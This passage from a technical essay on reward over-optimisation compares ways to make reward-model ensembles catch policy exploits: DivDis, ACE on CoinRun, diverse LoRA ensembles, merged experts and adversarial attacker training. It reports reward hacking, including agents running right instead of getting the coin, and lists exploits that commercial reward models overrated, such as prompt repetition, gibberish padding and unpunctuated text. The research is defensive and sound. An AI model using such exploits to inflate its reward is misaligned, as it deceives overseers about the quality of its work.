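Under the minimum rule, developers would skip the fourth step and keep every head. Completely independent heads would then reject too many outputs. If each of five heads accepted half of the unlabelled outputs independently of the others, only 3% would pass all five, and many good answers would be rejected. The strength of the penalty therefore determines how much of the policy's useful behaviour remains.

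DivDis also cannot correct mistakes in the labels. Every head must fit the labelled data, so if raters consistently prefer padded summaries, every head learns to prefer them. The heads can differ only where the labels leave the answer open, and only by using features that the shared network provides.

### The coin, again

Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to the game in which agents learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. Their algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), also combines labelled and unlabelled data to find several explanations of a reward. ACE is proprietary, and *CoinRun* describes its inputs and outputs but not its training loss.

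The labelled data recorded which situations earned a reward in levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, and ACE received the images from the first 50 time steps of each, without reward information. ACE produced two candidate reward functions from this data, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

The researchers tried two ways of using them. One agent, which they call prudent, trained on the average of the two rewards. For the other, a person looked at two images, each showing a situation that one of the candidates scored highly, and chose the one that showed the real goal. That agent then trained on the chosen reward for 100,000 time steps. These are the results on 50,000 new levels with the coin in random places:

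| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps right at random | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.7% |

The standard agent outperformed random movement to the right by 3.6 percentage points, the prudent agent by 9.9 and the last agent by 16.2. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent also turned back for coins it had passed. So a method that looks for alternative explanations found the reward that ordinary training had missed, and the prudent agent benefited without being told which explanation was correct.

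The prudent agent used the mean, so the experiment did not test the minimum. Even the best agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. *CoinRun* gives no score for an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it is unclear how much of this shortfall came from the learned reward and how much from lack of skill at the game.

CoinRun is an easy case in one respect, because there are only two obvious candidate rewards and almost any level with a misplaced coin distinguishes them. If the coin had stayed at the right-hand end in all 50 unlabelled levels, those levels could not have separated the two rewards. A reward model for text may have hundreds of plausible alternatives, and an ensemble of two or even ten members may not include the one that matters.

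### Diversity in the weights

Encouraging members to have different weights is simpler, because it needs no unlabelled examples. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, did this with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small add-ons that change a large network without retraining it. Where the original network multiplies its input z by a matrix W, the adapted one computes

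W·z + B·A·z

The matrix A reduces the input to a few numbers, and B turns those numbers into a correction. W stays fixed, and each member has its own A and B. The trained parameters in an ensemble of five equalled only 1.25% of the parameter count of Llama-2-7B, or 4.53% of that of a smaller model with 350 million parameters.

Zhai and colleagues found that adapters with different random starting values did not represent uncertainty well, and they suspected that the members were too similar. They therefore stacked the A matrices of all the members into one tall matrix and rewarded a high value of

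(sum of its singular values) / (square root of the sum of their squares)

The singular values show how many independent directions the matrix covers. With two members whose A matrices are each a single row of length 1, identical rows give singular values of 1.41 and 0 and a ratio of 1, while rows at right angles give two singular values of 1 and a ratio of 1.41. Maximising the ratio makes the adapters read different parts of the network's internal features.

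On human preferences between chat answers, a single fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B reward model was right 68.5% of the time, an ordinary adapter ensemble 71.0% and the diverse one 72.0%. With the smaller model, trained on Reddit summaries, the diversity term made no difference to accuracy, but it changed how disagreement grew as a policy trained. Disagreement in the ordinary ensemble rose quickly at first and then hardly distinguished good summaries from over-optimised ones, while in the diverse ensemble it kept rising as the policy moved further from where it started.

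Greater diversity did not help a policy trained on the ensemble's mean score. The policy still over-optimised significantly, but the over-optimisation disappeared when Zhai and colleagues subtracted a penalty based on the standard deviation of the scores. A diverse ensemble therefore needs a cautious aggregation rule to be of much use. Zhai and colleagues did not test using the minimum score, and they mainly compared their method with a single reward model, so that comparison does not show how much the diversity term added to an ordinary ensemble with the same penalty.

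Adapters with different weights can still score every output alike, for example if they use different features of the network that always rise and fall together. An and colleagues' penalty for value networks is more direct, because it acts on how the networks' estimates change with the action.

The way Zhai and colleagues trained their members would also be risky under the minimum rule, because their loss depends only on the members' average score. If one member gives the preferred answer a lead of 3 points and another has it trailing by 1, the average lead is 1, and the loss is the same as if both members had given it a lead of 1. The loss doesn't require each member to be a good reward model on its own, but the minimum can depend entirely on the worst one. Developers who planned to use the minimum would have to train each member on its own scores.

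Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, put the diversity inside a single reward model. They made eight copies, called experts, of some of its layers. One expert processes every token, and a router chooses which of the other seven also process it. After training, they merged the experts into one set of layers by taking a weighted average of their parameters, so the finished model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

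They compared the merged model with ensembles of four reward models that differed only in their seeds, combined by the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. When four or six routed experts were active during training, the policy generally reached higher evaluator scores with the merged model than with any seed ensemble, although its score still fell after a peak. The reward models were weak, however. On one set of human preferences about helpfulness, the ordinary single model was right 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing, and the best merged model 57.6%. Merging also rules out taking the minimum, because one network gives one score, and averaging the weights keeps any error that all the experts have learned.

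### Searching for disagreement

The methods above hope that members will differ on the outputs a policy eventually finds. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for those outputs in advance. They train a second policy, the attacker, to write answers that one reward model likes and another rejects. Whenever the first model's score r₁ is above the starting policy's average, the attacker's reward is

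r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y)

where λ is usually greater than 1, so that a low score from the second model counts for more than a high score from the first. The researchers keep the answers with an unusually large gap and pair each one with a good answer from the starting policy. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data, marking the attacker's answer as the worse of the two, and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working.

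In one experiment, the two reward models came from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and differed only in the seed that set the data order. On every test prompt, the attacker found an answer that the first model scored above average but a much larger evaluator model placed near the bottom. So models that differ only in a seed disagree about many very bad outputs, and taking the lower of their two scores would have worked on those.

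Disagreement also correlated much more strongly with the evaluator's score on the attacker's answers (−0.70) than on the starting policy's answers (−0.05). The near-zero correlation fits the weak link between disagreement and error that Gleave and Irving found on ordinary summaries. It is also a reason not to penalise disagreement everywhere, since small amounts are mostly noise.

Large commercial reward models had the same kind of weakness. Human judges agreed that the attack had succeeded in all the sampled cases for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, in 83% for a 70-billion Nemotron model and in 79% for a 340-billion one. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger Nemotron to text without punctuation. Even reward models from one developer can have quite different faults.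 Attacks on the smaller Nemotron did not work on the larger one, although the search had used a different, in-house model as the one whose scores had to disagree with the target's.

Policies trained against the improved reward models kept getting better for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary reward models. They did as well as or better than policies trained on an ensemble's mean, or on its mean minus a standard deviation. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 attack examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike.

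The attacker cannot find errors that both reward models share. Suppose λ is 2. An answer that scores 3 with the first model and −2 with the second earns the attacker 7 points. A bad answer that scores 3 with both earns −3, the same as a good answer with those scores. The search therefore moves away from shared errors, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss answers that all the models wrongly rate highly. Adding models to the search would not change this, because a bad answer that every model overrates can get the same scores as a good one.

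Adversarial training therefore fixes many of the errors that the minimum rule would have blocked anyway. The two methods may still be worth combining, because a member with fewer faults is more likely to block a bad output. But a larger share of the remaining exploits will work on every member.

To find those, developers need information from outside the ensemble, though a small amount may help a lot. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* also reports an experiment in which a single judge was given the correct answers to some of the mathematics problems before giving its verdicts. The policy's accuracy stayed stable throughout a long run when the judge was given 10% of the answers, and fell only slightly when it was given 1%.

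So few answers may have been enough because the rewards were log-probabilities. Suppose an exploit raises the judge's probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99% on problems where it has not seen the answer. This adds about 0.1 to the reward. If the judge gives the same solution a one-in-a-million probability of "Yes" when it has seen the answer, the reward on that problem is −13.8. Even if this happens on only 1% of problems, it lowers the average reward by 0.14, which is more than the exploit gains. A reward that could not fall so low would need more frequent checks against known answers. Most of what people ask language models to write has no answer key, so careful human judges would have to do the checking, and their mistakes would go uncorrected.
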